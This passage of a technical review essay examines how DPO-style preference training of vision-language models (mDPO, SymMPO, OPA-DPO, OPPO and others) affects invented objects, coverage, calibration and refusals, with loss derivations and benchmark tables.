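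The shortcut in the second row still lowers the total from 2.08 to 1.51. So mDPO doesn't rule out the shortcut, but it does add a reward that the model can get only by treating the two pictures differently.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared the two losses on the AMBER descriptions, using the same pairs and settings for both.

| Model | Training | Invented share | Coverage | Descriptions with an invention |
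|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 9.8% | 75.6% | 64.9% |
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 7.9% | 74.1% | 58.9% |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 4.9% | 67.4% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 7.4% | 51.8% | 34.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 6.5% | 55.1% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 4.4% | 52.4% | 24.5% |

The share of Bunny's descriptions that contained an invented object fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, but coverage also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%. Inventions fell proportionally much more than true mentions, although a stricter criterion for mentioning objects would have the same effect. LLaVA's result is harder to explain by caution, because its coverage rose slightly. LLaVA may have become better at telling which objects are there, or at guessing them.

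Both added terms seem necessary. On MMHalBench, adding only the image term to DPO raised Bunny's score by 0.22 and adding only the anchor raised it by 0.08, but adding both raised it by 0.68. About half of that 0.68 came from twelve questions with a false premise about the picture. On these, Bunny scored 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. This is encouraging, because rejecting a false premise requires comparing the question with the picture to some extent, or at least a tendency to challenge questions. But twelve questions is a very small sample.

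The image term also doesn't specify which difference between the pictures should matter. The crop is random, and nobody checks whether it removed anything the answer mentions. A model could satisfy the term by making every detailed answer less probable whenever a picture looks cropped.

### Preferences that come from the text

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, separate what the picture contributes to a preference from what the text contributes. Let G(m) be the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers when the model has the picture m. Then

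G(m) = log π(y⁺ | m, x) − log π(y⁻ | m, x) = T + V(m)

T = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)

T is the gap without any picture, and V(m) is the amount the picture adds. DPO rewards an increase in G(m) equally whether it comes from T or V(m).

Two theorems describe a model that barely responds to pictures. In the first, if G rises by at most δ when the original picture m replaces a damaged picture m′, then V also rises by at most δ. The proof is one line because T is the same for both pictures and cancels.

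The second theorem concerns insensitivity within an image. Suppose also that the damaged picture is nearly uninformative, so that it changes the log-probability of each answer by at most ε compared with no picture at all. V(m′) is then at most 2ε in size, and V(m) can be at most δ + 2ε. So even the intact picture does little to separate the right answer from the wrong one. (The theorem bounds the size of V(m) in both directions, which requires G to be nearly equal for the two pictures. The published condition limits the difference only from above.)

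For example, if δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, V(m) is at most 0.2. If T is 3 and V(m) is 0.2, the model favours the right answer by about 25 to 1, and the picture contributes a factor of only 1.2 to those odds.

Feng and colleagues infer from their second theorem that G(m) must be near zero in such a model. That doesn't follow, since G is 3.2 in this example. The mistake matters because their remedy combines a response term that increases G(m) with an image term like mDPO's, which they say provably fixes both kinds of insensitivity. But the response term can increase G by increasing T, and the image term can fall without changing V if the damaged picture makes both answers less probable by the same factor.

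The theorems also describe what follows if a model is insensitive, but they don't show that DPO makes it insensitive. The evidence for insensitivity is a plot of LLaVA's hidden states at the last token for 200 samples of original and damaged pictures. The two groups largely overlap after DPO, but they also overlapped before it.

Feng and colleagues make a damaged picture by masking a random 9% of the original. They repeat this 30 times and keep the version whose CLIP representation is least similar to the original's. This is more selective than a random crop, but their final loss sets a demanding target. The preferred answer's average log-probability per token must be 4.5 higher with the original than with the masked picture, which makes each token about 90 times as probable on average. Suppose the picture shows a dog and a woman with a phone, and the mask hides the dog. The sentence about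 the dog should become less probable, but the target covers the whole answer, including the parts about the woman and her phone, which are still visible.

One comparison by Feng and colleagues suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on removing the right content from the picture. When they rotated the picture instead of masking it, almost everything in the preferred answer remained true of the rejected picture. The share of AMBER descriptions that included something invented still fell from 36.4% to 12.5%, compared with 10.3% for the selective masks. Both versions also included the ordinary preference term, which may account for most of the drop. The choice of picture mattered more on MMHalBench, where rotation scored 2.47 and the selective masks scored 3.03. Coverage with the selective masks fell from 51.0% to 46.7%, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a more conservative style.

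### Two pictures that reverse the ranking

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to image terms on mathematical grounds. When the same answer is compared under two pictures, the constants Z(m, x) and Z(m′, x) differ and don't cancel, but mDPO leaves them out. The objection is correct, because preferences between answers to the same input fix rewards only up to a constant for that input. They don't determine how a reward under one picture compares with a reward under another. The image term may still be useful, but it doesn't follow from the theory behind DPO.

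Their alternative, SymMPO, uses two similar pictures and an answer for each. Let y be the preferred answer for picture m, and y′ the preferred answer for picture m′. The loss requires the model to rank y above y′ for the first picture and y′ above y for the second:

loss = −log σ(r(m, y) − r(m, y′)) − log σ(r(m′, y′) − r(m′, y))

Each half of the loss compares two answers under one picture, so Z cancels in both. Suppose one photograph shows the woman sitting on a bench, the other shows her standing on grass, and each answer describes one of them. Before training, the loss is 2 × 0.693, or 1.386. If training lowers the log-probability of the bench answer by 20 for both photographs, the half for the grass photograph falls to 0.127, but the half for the bench photograph rises to 2.127, so the total rises to 2.254.

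This holds for every change that doesn't depend on the picture. Adding the two gaps inside the loss cancels the text's contribution T and leaves β times the change in V(m) − V(m′). Because −log σ is convex, the loss can't fall below 1.386 unless that change is positive. To get below 1.386, the picture must therefore influence the model's choice between the two answers more than it did before training.

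Only this part of SymMPO has that guarantee. The full loss also contains the ordinary DPO term, an anchor for each preferred answer, and a small penalty if the two gaps differ in size. The guarantee also doesn't cover which feature of the picture determines the model's preference. SymMPO pairs each picture with its nearest neighbour in the training collection, as measured by CLIP, and two paired park photographs can differ in a litter bin as well as a bench.

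Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, cancel the text's contribution in another way. They measure how much a model's preference for the right answer grows when the input includes a helpful caption. For models trained with DPO and two variants of it, the growth was close to zero. Models with more growth hallucinated less, though this is only a correlation. They then reward the growth directly with a term of the form

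−log σ([r⁺ − r⁻ with the caption] − [r⁺ − r⁻ without it])

Applied to the picture instead of the caption, this would reward an increase in V(m). A model couldn't satisfy it by making both answers less probable when the picture is damaged, because the two decreases would cancel out. But Ko and colleagues also include a term that rewards the model for preferring the right answer when the caption is missing. This is sensible while the model still has the picture, but if the picture were missing instead, the same term would reward guessing.

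For claims of absence, the reversed ranking has another advantage over damaged pictures. Cropping a picture that has no bench leaves "There is no bench" true, so the model shouldn't be trained to make the sentence less probable. The sentence is false for a second picture that contains a bench, so lowering its probability there is correct.

### What the label compares

All of these losses depend on labels, which have their own weaknesses. For SymMPO, a vision-language model writes a caption, and DeepSeek-V3, working only from text, checks the answers against it. So the label depends on the caption, which tends to cover the main objects and leave out fine detail. Liu, Song and colleagues suggest that this is why both mDPO and SymMPO did worse than plain DPO on a test of detailed descriptions.

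A grader that can see the picture may still not use it. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested multimodal reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers, and found that they had learned shortcuts that relied on the text alone. These shortcuts worked well on data like the models' training data but failed on other data.

Even a perfect grader compares the answer only with the picture, not with what the model registered. If the model writes that there is a bench, that sentence may be true or false, and in either case the model may or may not have based it on something it registered in the picture.

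| Basis of the sentence | Is there a bench? | Label | Did the model report what it registered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model registered a bench | Yes | Rewarded | Yes |
| The model guessed from the scene | Yes | Rewarded | No |
| The model registered a low wall as a bench | No | Penalized | Yes, mistakenly |
| The model guessed from the scene | No | Penalized | No |

The label agrees with the aim only in the first and last rows. In the second row, it rewards the lucky guess about the bench. In the third, it penalizes a model for reporting what it registered. That penalty can be useful if it improves the model's perception, but it can also train the model to rely less on the picture. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gives an example from training on conflicts between images and text. DPO made Qwen2.5-VL-7B follow misleading images less often, but in one of the two evidence orders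 tested, the model favoured text even more than before.

Preference training rewards guessing more when the guesses are more often right. Suppose that 70% of the training photographs of people on the phone in a park include a bench, and each pair consists of "there is a bench" and "there is no bench", with the true sentence preferred. A model that ignores the pictures can get its average loss down to 0.61, by setting the reward gap between the two sentences to the log odds of a bench, log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A model that uses the pictures well can get close to zero, so DPO rewards using them. But if 95% of the photographs included a bench, guessing alone would bring the loss down to 0.20, and using the pictures could reduce it by at most another 0.20.

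Guessing also makes the model much too confident. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.85 raises the log-odds of "bench" by 8.5, which multiplies its odds by about 4,800. A model that started at even odds would write "bench" 99.98% of the time, even though it would be right only 70% of the time. Training usually stops before reaching this optimum, but it pushes the model toward it.

### Why guessing pays

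The model could also write "I can't tell". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why scoring rules discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper lists give no credit for "I don't know".

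A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns p − L(1 − p), which is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, answering gains points on average only above 75% confidence. At 60% confidence the average is a loss of 0.6 points, and at 90% it is a gain of 0.6. Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3. They recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

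*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 4,326 factual questions without pictures. The models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but with one point deducted for each error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Anyone choosing by accuracy would therefore have kept the version that guessed more. When the questions came with a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by never answering.

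Preference pairs have a similar problem. Suppose raters prefer a true answer to an abstention and an abstention to a false answer, which is also the order in OpenAI's guidelines for its models. When a pair consists of a guess and "I can't tell", the guess wins if it is true, so DPO favours guessing whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be true. This threshold is the same however harmful a false answer would be, because the pair records which answer is better but not by how much. Counting each pair with a false guess three times would raise the threshold to 75%. If the pairs contain no abstentions, the training never directly rewards abstaining.

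A penalty for wrong answers makes a model answer only when it is confident, whatever the source of that confidence. If 90% of such photographs include a bench, a model that ignores the image can justifiably be 90% confident that one is present, and answering earns it 0.6 points on average even with a penalty of 3. The scoring rule can therefore correct poor calibration without making the model report what it perceives.

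### Labels that could reach more of the aim

Preference labels can show whether an answer depends on the picture if they cover edited versions of the same picture and the preferred answer changes with the edit. A label for one answer about one picture isn't enough to show this.

| First picture | Second picture | Preferred for the first | Preferred for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible bench | The same scene with only the bench removed | "There is a bench" | "There is no bench" |
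| A visible bench | The same scene with the bench covered | "There is a bench" | "I can't tell" |
| Visible empty grass | The same scene with the grass covered | "There is no bench" | "I can't tell" |

Together, these labels would serve the strong reading of "report only what you perceive". The first row covers presence and absence, and the other two cover the limits of the model's view. In the second row, the person who made the picture knows there is a bench behind the cover but still marks "there is a bench" as the worse answer. The label penalizes a true guess, which ordinary labels never do.

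Each row needs controls. A model could learn to write "I can't tell" whenever it detects a cover anywhere, so some pictures should have a cover over a tree while the bench stays in view. Others should have a tree removed but the bench left in place, so that the model doesn't treat signs of editing as evidence that the bench is gone. With these controls and the symmetric loss, training would no longer reward guessing from typical scenes, at least for the kinds of object and edit in the training data. Weighting the pairs by how serious an error would be could then set how sure the model should be before it answers.

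Such labels would still be based only on what the model writes. For a new, unedited photograph, they can't show whether the model wrote "bench" because of the picture, or whether a model that wrote "I can't tell" had detected the bench. Someone could add a probe of the hidden states as another grader, but training might then change the probe's output without changing what the answers depend on.

If a frozen image encoder produces the same visual tokens with and without the bench, no label can make the language model rank the answers differently for the two pictures, so the symmetric loss for that pair can't fall below 1.386.

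## What preference training has changed in experiments

Preference training reliably reduces the number of objects that models invent, often by more than half. It is harder to tell whether the models use the picture better or are just more cautious or brief.

Early methods relied on people to find errors. For RLHF-V (2024), annotators corrected the false parts of a model's answers, and training focused on the corrected passages. Most later methods use programs or other models to find the errors, or have the model generate its own preference pairs.

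### How researchers make the pairs

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, had LLaVA-1.5 answer 4,800 prompts and GPT-4V correct the answers with as few changes as possible. They argue that DPO can hardly teach a model a corrected answer that it would almost never have written itself. Their method, OPA-DPO, therefore first trains the model to imitate good answers, then applies DPO with an image term and anchors like mDPO's. CHAIR-DPO, the method of Compagnoni and colleagues, uses an object detector to choose between two of the model's own answers.

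In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first find pictures that lead the model to guess. They cover an object, such as a train on a railway line, and keep the picture if the model still mentions the object in at least five of ten descriptions. They then collect pairs of sentences that continue the same description. The preferred sentence names only objects that a detector finds in the altered picture, and the rejected one names at least one object that the detector doesn't find.

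The model can also produce both the preferred and the rejected answer itself. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention to locate the relevant part of a picture. The model gives the preferred answer when it also receives a crop of that part, and the rejected answer when that part is erased. A second set of pairs compares answers given for clean pictures with answers given for noisy ones.

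In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) keep the answer the same and vary the picture. Their method, Oriented Pickup Preference Optimization (OPPO), makes one copy of the picture that enlarges the part the model attends to and another with heavy noise. Besides the ordinary DPO term, the loss rewards the model for raising a true answer's probability more with the enlarged copy than with the original, and more with the original than with the noisy copy.

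*DA-DPO* starts from 180,000 existing preference pairs, whose rejected answers either were generated from degraded images or contain errors that a language model inserted. It gives easy pairs less weight in training and compares the resulting model with one trained with plain DPO on the same data.

### Before and after on AMBER

All of these papers report results on the AMBER descriptions. The table also includes scores on general visual question-answering tests (GQA, SEED-Bench, MMMU and VQAv2). A dash means the paper's main comparison gives no figure for that base model.

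| Method | Base model | Invented share | Coverage | Descriptions with an invention | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.7 → 2.2% | 51.6 → 47.9% | 34.7 → 11.6% | – |
| CHAIR-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.6 → 3.0% | 51.7 → 46.6% | 35.0 → 14.7% | SEED-Bench 61.6 → 60.7, MMMU 34.2 → 35.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | LLaVA-MORE-8B | 8.1 → 2.6% | 53.2 → 49.7% | 38.4 → 14.2% | SEED-Bench 64.1 → 64.1, MMMU 39.4 → 36.8 |
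| HII-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4 → 2.7% | – | 35.5 → 13.5% | VQAv2 78.5 → 77.8 |
| P²-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 → 5.9% | – | 36.4 → 26.7% | – |
| P²-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4 → 3.9% | – | 29.0 → 24.9% | – |
| OPPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.8 → 2.3% | 50.1 → 59.3% | 40.4 → 14.9% | – |
| OPPO | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 8.7 → 3.9% | 61.1 → 58.0% | 49.7 → 26.4% | – |
| OPPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.6 → 4.0% | 54.6 → 55.8% | 21.1 → 19.2% | – |
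| Plain DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 → 5.5% | 51.0 → 58.4% | 36.4 → 35.7% | GQA 62.0 → 45.3 |
| DA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 → 4.3% | 51.0 → 57.4% | 36.4 → 28.0% | GQA 62.0 → 59.8 |
| DA-DPO | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 8.4 → 7.0% | 74.8 → 64.1% | 70.4 → 51.8% | GQA 59.6 → 59.2 |

The papers measured the base models separately, so small differences between rows mean little. P²-DPO's result is also uncertain because the paper gives two figures for what appears to be the same trained LLaVA-1.5 model, 26.7% in the main comparison and 29.3% in the test of the method's components.

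All the base models are small, and most are old. Most of these papers use the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. The gains are smaller on newer models. OPPO reduced the share of descriptions containing something invented by 63% for LLaVA-1.5 but by only 9% for Qwen2.5-VL, a model from early 2025. For P²-DPO, the reductions were 27% for LLaVA-1.5, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. These results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how the same training would affect a frontier model of late 2026.

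Preference training doesn't always make a model more cautious. In the *DA-DPO* experiments, plain DPO raised the coverage of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 52.4% to 61.9%. The share of mentioned things that were invented fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.6%, but the share of descriptions with at least one invention rose from 33.9% to 45.7%, presumably because the model mentioned many more things.

### Could a stricter criterion explain the results?

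When coverage falls along with inventions, as it did with OPA-DPO and CHAIR-DPO, the model may just require more evidence before mentioning an object. The signal-detection formulas give a rough estimate of how much this would reduce coverage.

Let H be coverage and i the invented share. For every 100 objects that are really in the pictures, the model invents about

100 × H × i / (1 − i)

For LLaVA-1.5 this number was 4.3 before OPA-DPO and 1.1 afterwards. To turn it into a rate of false mentions F, we have to assume how many absent objects the model might have been tempted to mention. A stricter criterion lowers z(H) and z(F) by the same amount, so if nothing else changed,

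predicted coverage = Φ(z(H before) + z(F after) − z(F before))

The prediction for OPA-DPO is 29% with one tempting absent object for every real one, and 34% with ten. The table gives the same range for other methods, including REVERSE, whose large loss of coverage came up in the first section.

| Method | Base model | Inventions per 100 real objects | Coverage if only the criterion changed | Actual coverage |
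|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVERSE | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.3 → 1.1 | 30–35% | 27% |
| OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.3 → 1.1 | 29–34% | 48% |
| CHAIR-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.3 → 1.4 | 34–38% | 47% |
| OPPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.8 → 1.4 | 30–34% | 59% |
| OPPO | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 5.8 → 2.4 | 45–49% | 58% |
| DA-DPO | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 6.9 → 4.8 | 69–71% | 64% |

A stricter criterion is enough to explain the results of REVERSE and of DA-DPO on LLaVA-OneVision, where DA-DPO lost more real objects than the calculation predicts. The other methods kept more coverage than they would have with a stricter criterion alone, so on this estimate they also improved sensitivity.

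The estimate depends on the strong assumption that the evidence for all real objects follows a single bell curve. If most true mentions are of large, obvious objects, a model can drop its doubtful mentions and lose few true ones, so a stricter criterion would reduce coverage less than predicted in the table. Better guessing about typical scenes would also appear as higher sensitivity in this estimate.

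The intermediate results for OPA-DPO suggest that its two steps affect coverage differently. Imitating the corrected and reference answers reduced the share of descriptions with an invention from 34.7% to 23.2% and slightly raised coverage, from 51.6% to 52.8%. DPO, the preference step, then halved the share with an invention to 11.6% but lowered coverage to 47.9%, so it accounted for the whole loss of coverage. The 13-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern.

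But the preference step can't have only made the model more cautious either. When Yang, Luo and colleagues left out the imitation step, coverage after DPO was almost the same (48.0%), but 22.6% of descriptions contained an invention, about twice as many as when they included it.

Yes-or-no questions show the criterion more clearly. The paper reports accuracy and precision on the hardest version of POPE. Half of these questions are about absent objects, so we can calculate the other columns.

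| Model | Accuracy | Precision | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% | 89.1% | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| After imitation | 82.5% | 95.4% | 68% | 3% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| After DPO as well | 82.6% | 95.6% | 68% | 3% | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The main change on these questions is that the trained model needs stronger evidence before it says "yes". It wrongly says "yes" about a third as often, but it also misses 32% of the objects that are present, up from 20%. The preference step had almost no effect on these results, although it halved the share of descriptions that included something invented. Yang, Luo and colleagues call the trained models "slightly conservative" and acknowledge that the models may omit ambiguous details.

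CHAIR-DPO shows the same trade-off with β, the constant that keeps the model close to its starting point. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing invented content from 18.4% to 14.7%, but it also reduced coverage from 48.7% to 46.6%.

One description in the paper by Compagnoni and colleagues also shows a model reporting an absence. For a picture of a red bus on a desert road, LLaVA-MORE originally invented four people and two benches. After training, it wrote that there were no other vehicles or pedestrians in the vicinity. The strong reading of "report only what you perceive" requires this kind of statement, but this is only one example. The labels don't favor such statements, because a script that looks for object words can easily count "no bench" as a mention of a bench.

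### Fewer inventions without labels about the picture

Preference training can make a model invent less even when the labels contain no independent information about the picture. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own description, including any errors, as the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the same description with some sentences replaced by new ones about objects that often appear alongside those already mentioned. The model writes the new sentences without seeing the picture, and nobody checks whether the added objects are absent from it.

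After LLaVA-1.5 was trained on about 130,000 of these pairs, the share of its descriptions with an invention fell from 51.0% to 23.2% on another test of descriptions, and the invented share fell from 13.7% to 5.1%. The labels came from the model's own descriptions, so they can't have corrected its mistakes about particular pictures. The training may have taught the model to rely more on what it had already registered, or to be less likely to mention objects merely because they fit the scene. It may also have taught the model to avoid the wording of the added sentences, which begin with a stock phrase such as "A [object] appears".

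This result makes the others harder to interpret. If training without any outside check on the picture can halve the share of descriptions that contain an invention, a similar drop after training with a detector or GPT-4V doesn't show that the model learned from their corrections.

### Evidence that the picture matters more

OPPO comes closest to testing whether the picture's content matters during training. In one version, Zou and colleagues randomly shifted the attention maps, so the supposedly clearer picture enlarged an irrelevant region.

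| Training of LLaVA-NeXT | Descriptions with an invention (Object HalBench) | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 85.5% |
| OPPO without the comparison of pictures | 9.0% | 86.5% |
| OPPO enlarging a random region | 7.5% | 86.4% |
| OPPO enlarging the relevant region | 4.3% | 87.9% |

Comparing pictures reduced the share of descriptions containing something invented from 9.0% to 4.3%. Enlarging a random region instead of the relevant one produced only about a third of that reduction, and it did not help on POPE. This is good evidence that the content of the pictures affected what the model learned.

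Another result suggests the opposite. Zou and colleagues measured how much training widened the gap between the log-probabilities of accurate and invented answers. With the picture, OPPO widened it by 0.50 and plain DPO by 0.44. Without the picture, OPPO widened it by 0.51 and plain DPO by 0.53.

In the notation of the previous section, the gap is T + V(m) with the picture and T without it. Subtracting the change without the picture from the change with it suggests that the picture's contribution, V(m), hardly changed under OPPO (−0.01) and fell slightly under plain DPO (−0.09). The researchers regard OPPO's smaller change without the picture as a good sign, and OPPO does better than DPO by this measure. But both methods also seem to have widened the gap by making accurate answers more plausible as text. The subtraction is only approximate, since the figures are shifts between distributions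 of normalized log-probabilities.

The paper also plots averaged hidden states from the last layer, before and after OPPO, for a picture alone, a picture with a true answer and a picture with a false answer. The three groups are further apart after training. However, two of the groups include the text of an answer, so the wording could separate them whatever the picture shows.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by training two linear probes to detect whether an object is present, one before preference training and one after, using hidden states from before the model writes anything. If the second probe were more accurate, preference training would have improved the evidence available to the answer. If the probes were equally accurate but the answers improved, preference training would have changed how the model uses or reports evidence it already had.

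### Covered and removed objects

HII-DPO's labels can penalize a true guess, like the label proposed in the previous section for a covered bench. If a train is behind the cover, the detector can't find it, so a sentence that mentions the train is labeled as invented.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested the result on about 800 other pictures with a covered object that had misled several models. They asked for a description and asked directly whether the object was visible.

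| Model | Mentions the covered object in a description | Says "yes" when asked whether it is visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.6 → 18.8% | 52.2 → 28.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 67.9 → 17.5% | 69.5 → 43.8% |

The training reduced false mentions in descriptions by about 73%, but false "yes" answers by only about 42%. The 13-billion-parameter model now rarely mentions the covered object unprompted, but still answers "yes" in 44% of cases when asked whether it is visible. The training seems to have changed what the model writes in descriptions more than what it can detect in the picture. If it had mainly improved the model's ability to detect that the object was not visible, we would expect the two reductions to be more similar.

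The test also can't detect a stricter criterion for answering "yes", because the object in question is covered in every picture. A model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on the direct questions. Asking the same questions about the original pictures would fix this.

An object can also be removed from a picture by editing it out instead of covering it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to delete or replace 30% of the objects mentioned in the question and answer. They train LLaVA-1.5 to give the original answer a higher probability with the original picture than with the edited one, and do the same with edited questions. Combined with ordinary preference pairs, this reduced hallucination rates on Object HalBench by 85.9%. But the image term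 has the same weakness as mDPO's, since a model could learn to respond to signs of editing.

Using covered pictures in this kind of comparison creates the same problem. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried this by adding covered and original pictures to the training data of SENTINEL, another preference method. The share of descriptions that mentioned covered objects fell from 38.8% to 8.6%, but accuracy on VQAv2 also fell, from 78.4% to 77.0%. They attribute such losses to the image term, because it also penalizes the parts of an answer that are still true of the covered picture. They expect the term to make models briefer and less willing to describe ambiguous regions.

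### Losses elsewhere

Some of the gains in the first table came with large losses on other measures. Plain DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage but reduced its accuracy on GQA, a test of reasoning about everyday photographs, from 62.0% to 45.3%. Giving the easy pairs less weight, as in *DA-DPO*, restored most of the lost accuracy. Deleting the easiest half of the pairs restored less of it (56.3%).

The ability to read text in pictures seems especially vulnerable to preference training. In tests by Yang, Guo and colleagues, training with mDPO reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, from 58.2% to 47.3%. Training with HII-DPO left it unchanged.

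Zou and colleagues found that preference training lowered accuracy on the partly unreadable documents from *Seeing is Believing?* from 43.5% to 29.0% with DPO, 27.8% with mDPO and 31.6% with OPPO. They suggest that the models became worse at following the test's long instructions, which may be part of the reason. Even so, the result means that training a model not to invent objects can make it less accurate in one of the situations where inventions do the most harm.

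General tests often fail to detect such losses. OPPO's average score on three of these tests rose from 58.2 to 58.6. CHAIR-DPO improved LLaVA-1.5's results on MMMU but lowered LLaVA-MORE's, so the side effects depend on the base model as well as the method.

### Refusing questions that the picture can't answer

A model that describes fewer absent things may still fail to tell the user what the picture leaves open. In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 28 models 12,158 questions that they consider unanswerable from the picture. On average, the models declined to answer 21.3% of them. Refusal rates ranged from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B, although these two models are similar in size. Model size was only weakly related to refusal (correlation 0.46).

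The average is low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They gave a larger set to five strong models and kept only the questions that at least three of them tried to answer. The 21.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often models decline unanswerable questions in general. The models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are also well behind those of late 2026.

Many of the refusals would have little to do with what the model can see. About a third of the questions are subjective or philosophical, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living things. Others are vague ("the thing") or depend on events outside the frame. About 22% rest on a false premise, such as a question about a blizzard when the picture shows elephants by the water. For these, the most useful reply is to correct the premise rather than refuse, which requires the model to compare the question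 with the picture.

A high refusal rate also doesn't guarantee good explanations. Llama-3.2-90B refused most often, but a language model acting as judge gave it the lowest scores for its explanations and for overall helpfulness.

Zhu and colleagues also trained models to decline such questions, using both supervised examples and DPO, and report that this improved their refusals. The benchmark by itself doesn't measure needless refusals, because a model that declined every question would score 100%. Gemma 4 E4B did refuse needlessly in the test by Pramono and colleagues. Training for refusals therefore needs answerable questions alongside the unanswerable ones, ideally about nearly identical pictures.

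### Should the answer change when the picture gets worse?

P²-DPO and a method from the 2026 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) use noisy pictures for nearly opposite purposes. In P²-DPO's noisy pairs, the model receives the noisy picture, but the preferred answer is one it produced with access to the clean picture. Zhang and colleagues want the model to recognize what the picture shows despite the noise. At a moderate noise level, the model's F1 score on POPE was more than four points higher than before training.

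This is useful if the noise leaves enough evidence for the answer. If it doesn't, the training rewards the model for stating details it can no longer make out. The researchers mention correct answers about pictures that people find hard to recognize. The model may be picking up detail that people miss or guessing well, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, rewarded a model for becoming less confident when the picture gets worse. They first added noise to the parts of pictures that contained the answer. Accuracy fell sharply as the noise increased, but the models' confidence hardly changed. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on 1,936 questions, each with a clean and a noisy picture.

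They calculate confidence from the model's word probabilities. For each token, they average −log p over the k most probable tokens, and then average the results over the whole answer. For k of 2 or more, the number is generally higher when one token dominates. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.7. (The paper says that a lower value means greater certainty, but its reward makes sense only if a higher value does.)

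If C is the confidence with the clean picture and C′ the confidence with the noisy one, the calibration reward is

α · tanh(β(C − C′)) + (2A − 1) · Cₙ

A is 1 if the answer to the clean picture is right and 0 otherwise, and Cₙ is C on a normalized scale. The first term rewards a drop in confidence when noise is added. The second rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones. If α and β are both 1, C − C′ is 2 and Cₙ is 0.8, the two terms add up to 0.96 + 0.8 = 1.76 for a right answer and 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16 for a wrong one. The full reward also includes separate points for a right answer and for the correct format.

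The first term discourages answering from habit, because a model that writes "bench" from its language prior is about equally confident with both pictures and so gets no reward from this term. But a model could also earn the reward by detecting noise and lowering its confidence every time, even when the bench is still plain to see, because the term doesn't measure whether the noise hid anything that the answer needed.

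Du and colleagues report an overall gain of 8.8% on four benchmarks, but this combines the effect of the reward with that of a procedure at answer time. In that procedure, the model votes over several attempts, reconsiders its answer, and receives criticism and votes from a second, expert model. The confidence in the reward is a number computed from word probabilities, so users benefit only if the system shows it to them in some form.

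### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to give two confidence scores, one for what they see and one for how they reason from it. A single score trained only on whether the final answer is right does not distinguish misreading a bar in a chart from reading it correctly and then miscalculating.

Suppose a model is 60% confident that it has read the chart correctly and 95% confident in its calculation. If the two are independent and the answer requires both, the combined confidence is 57%. If the model reports both numbers instead of only the 57%, the user can see that the reading is the weaker step and send a clearer picture. Reporting them separately would also ease the problem with single confidence scores that came up in the missing-picture tests.

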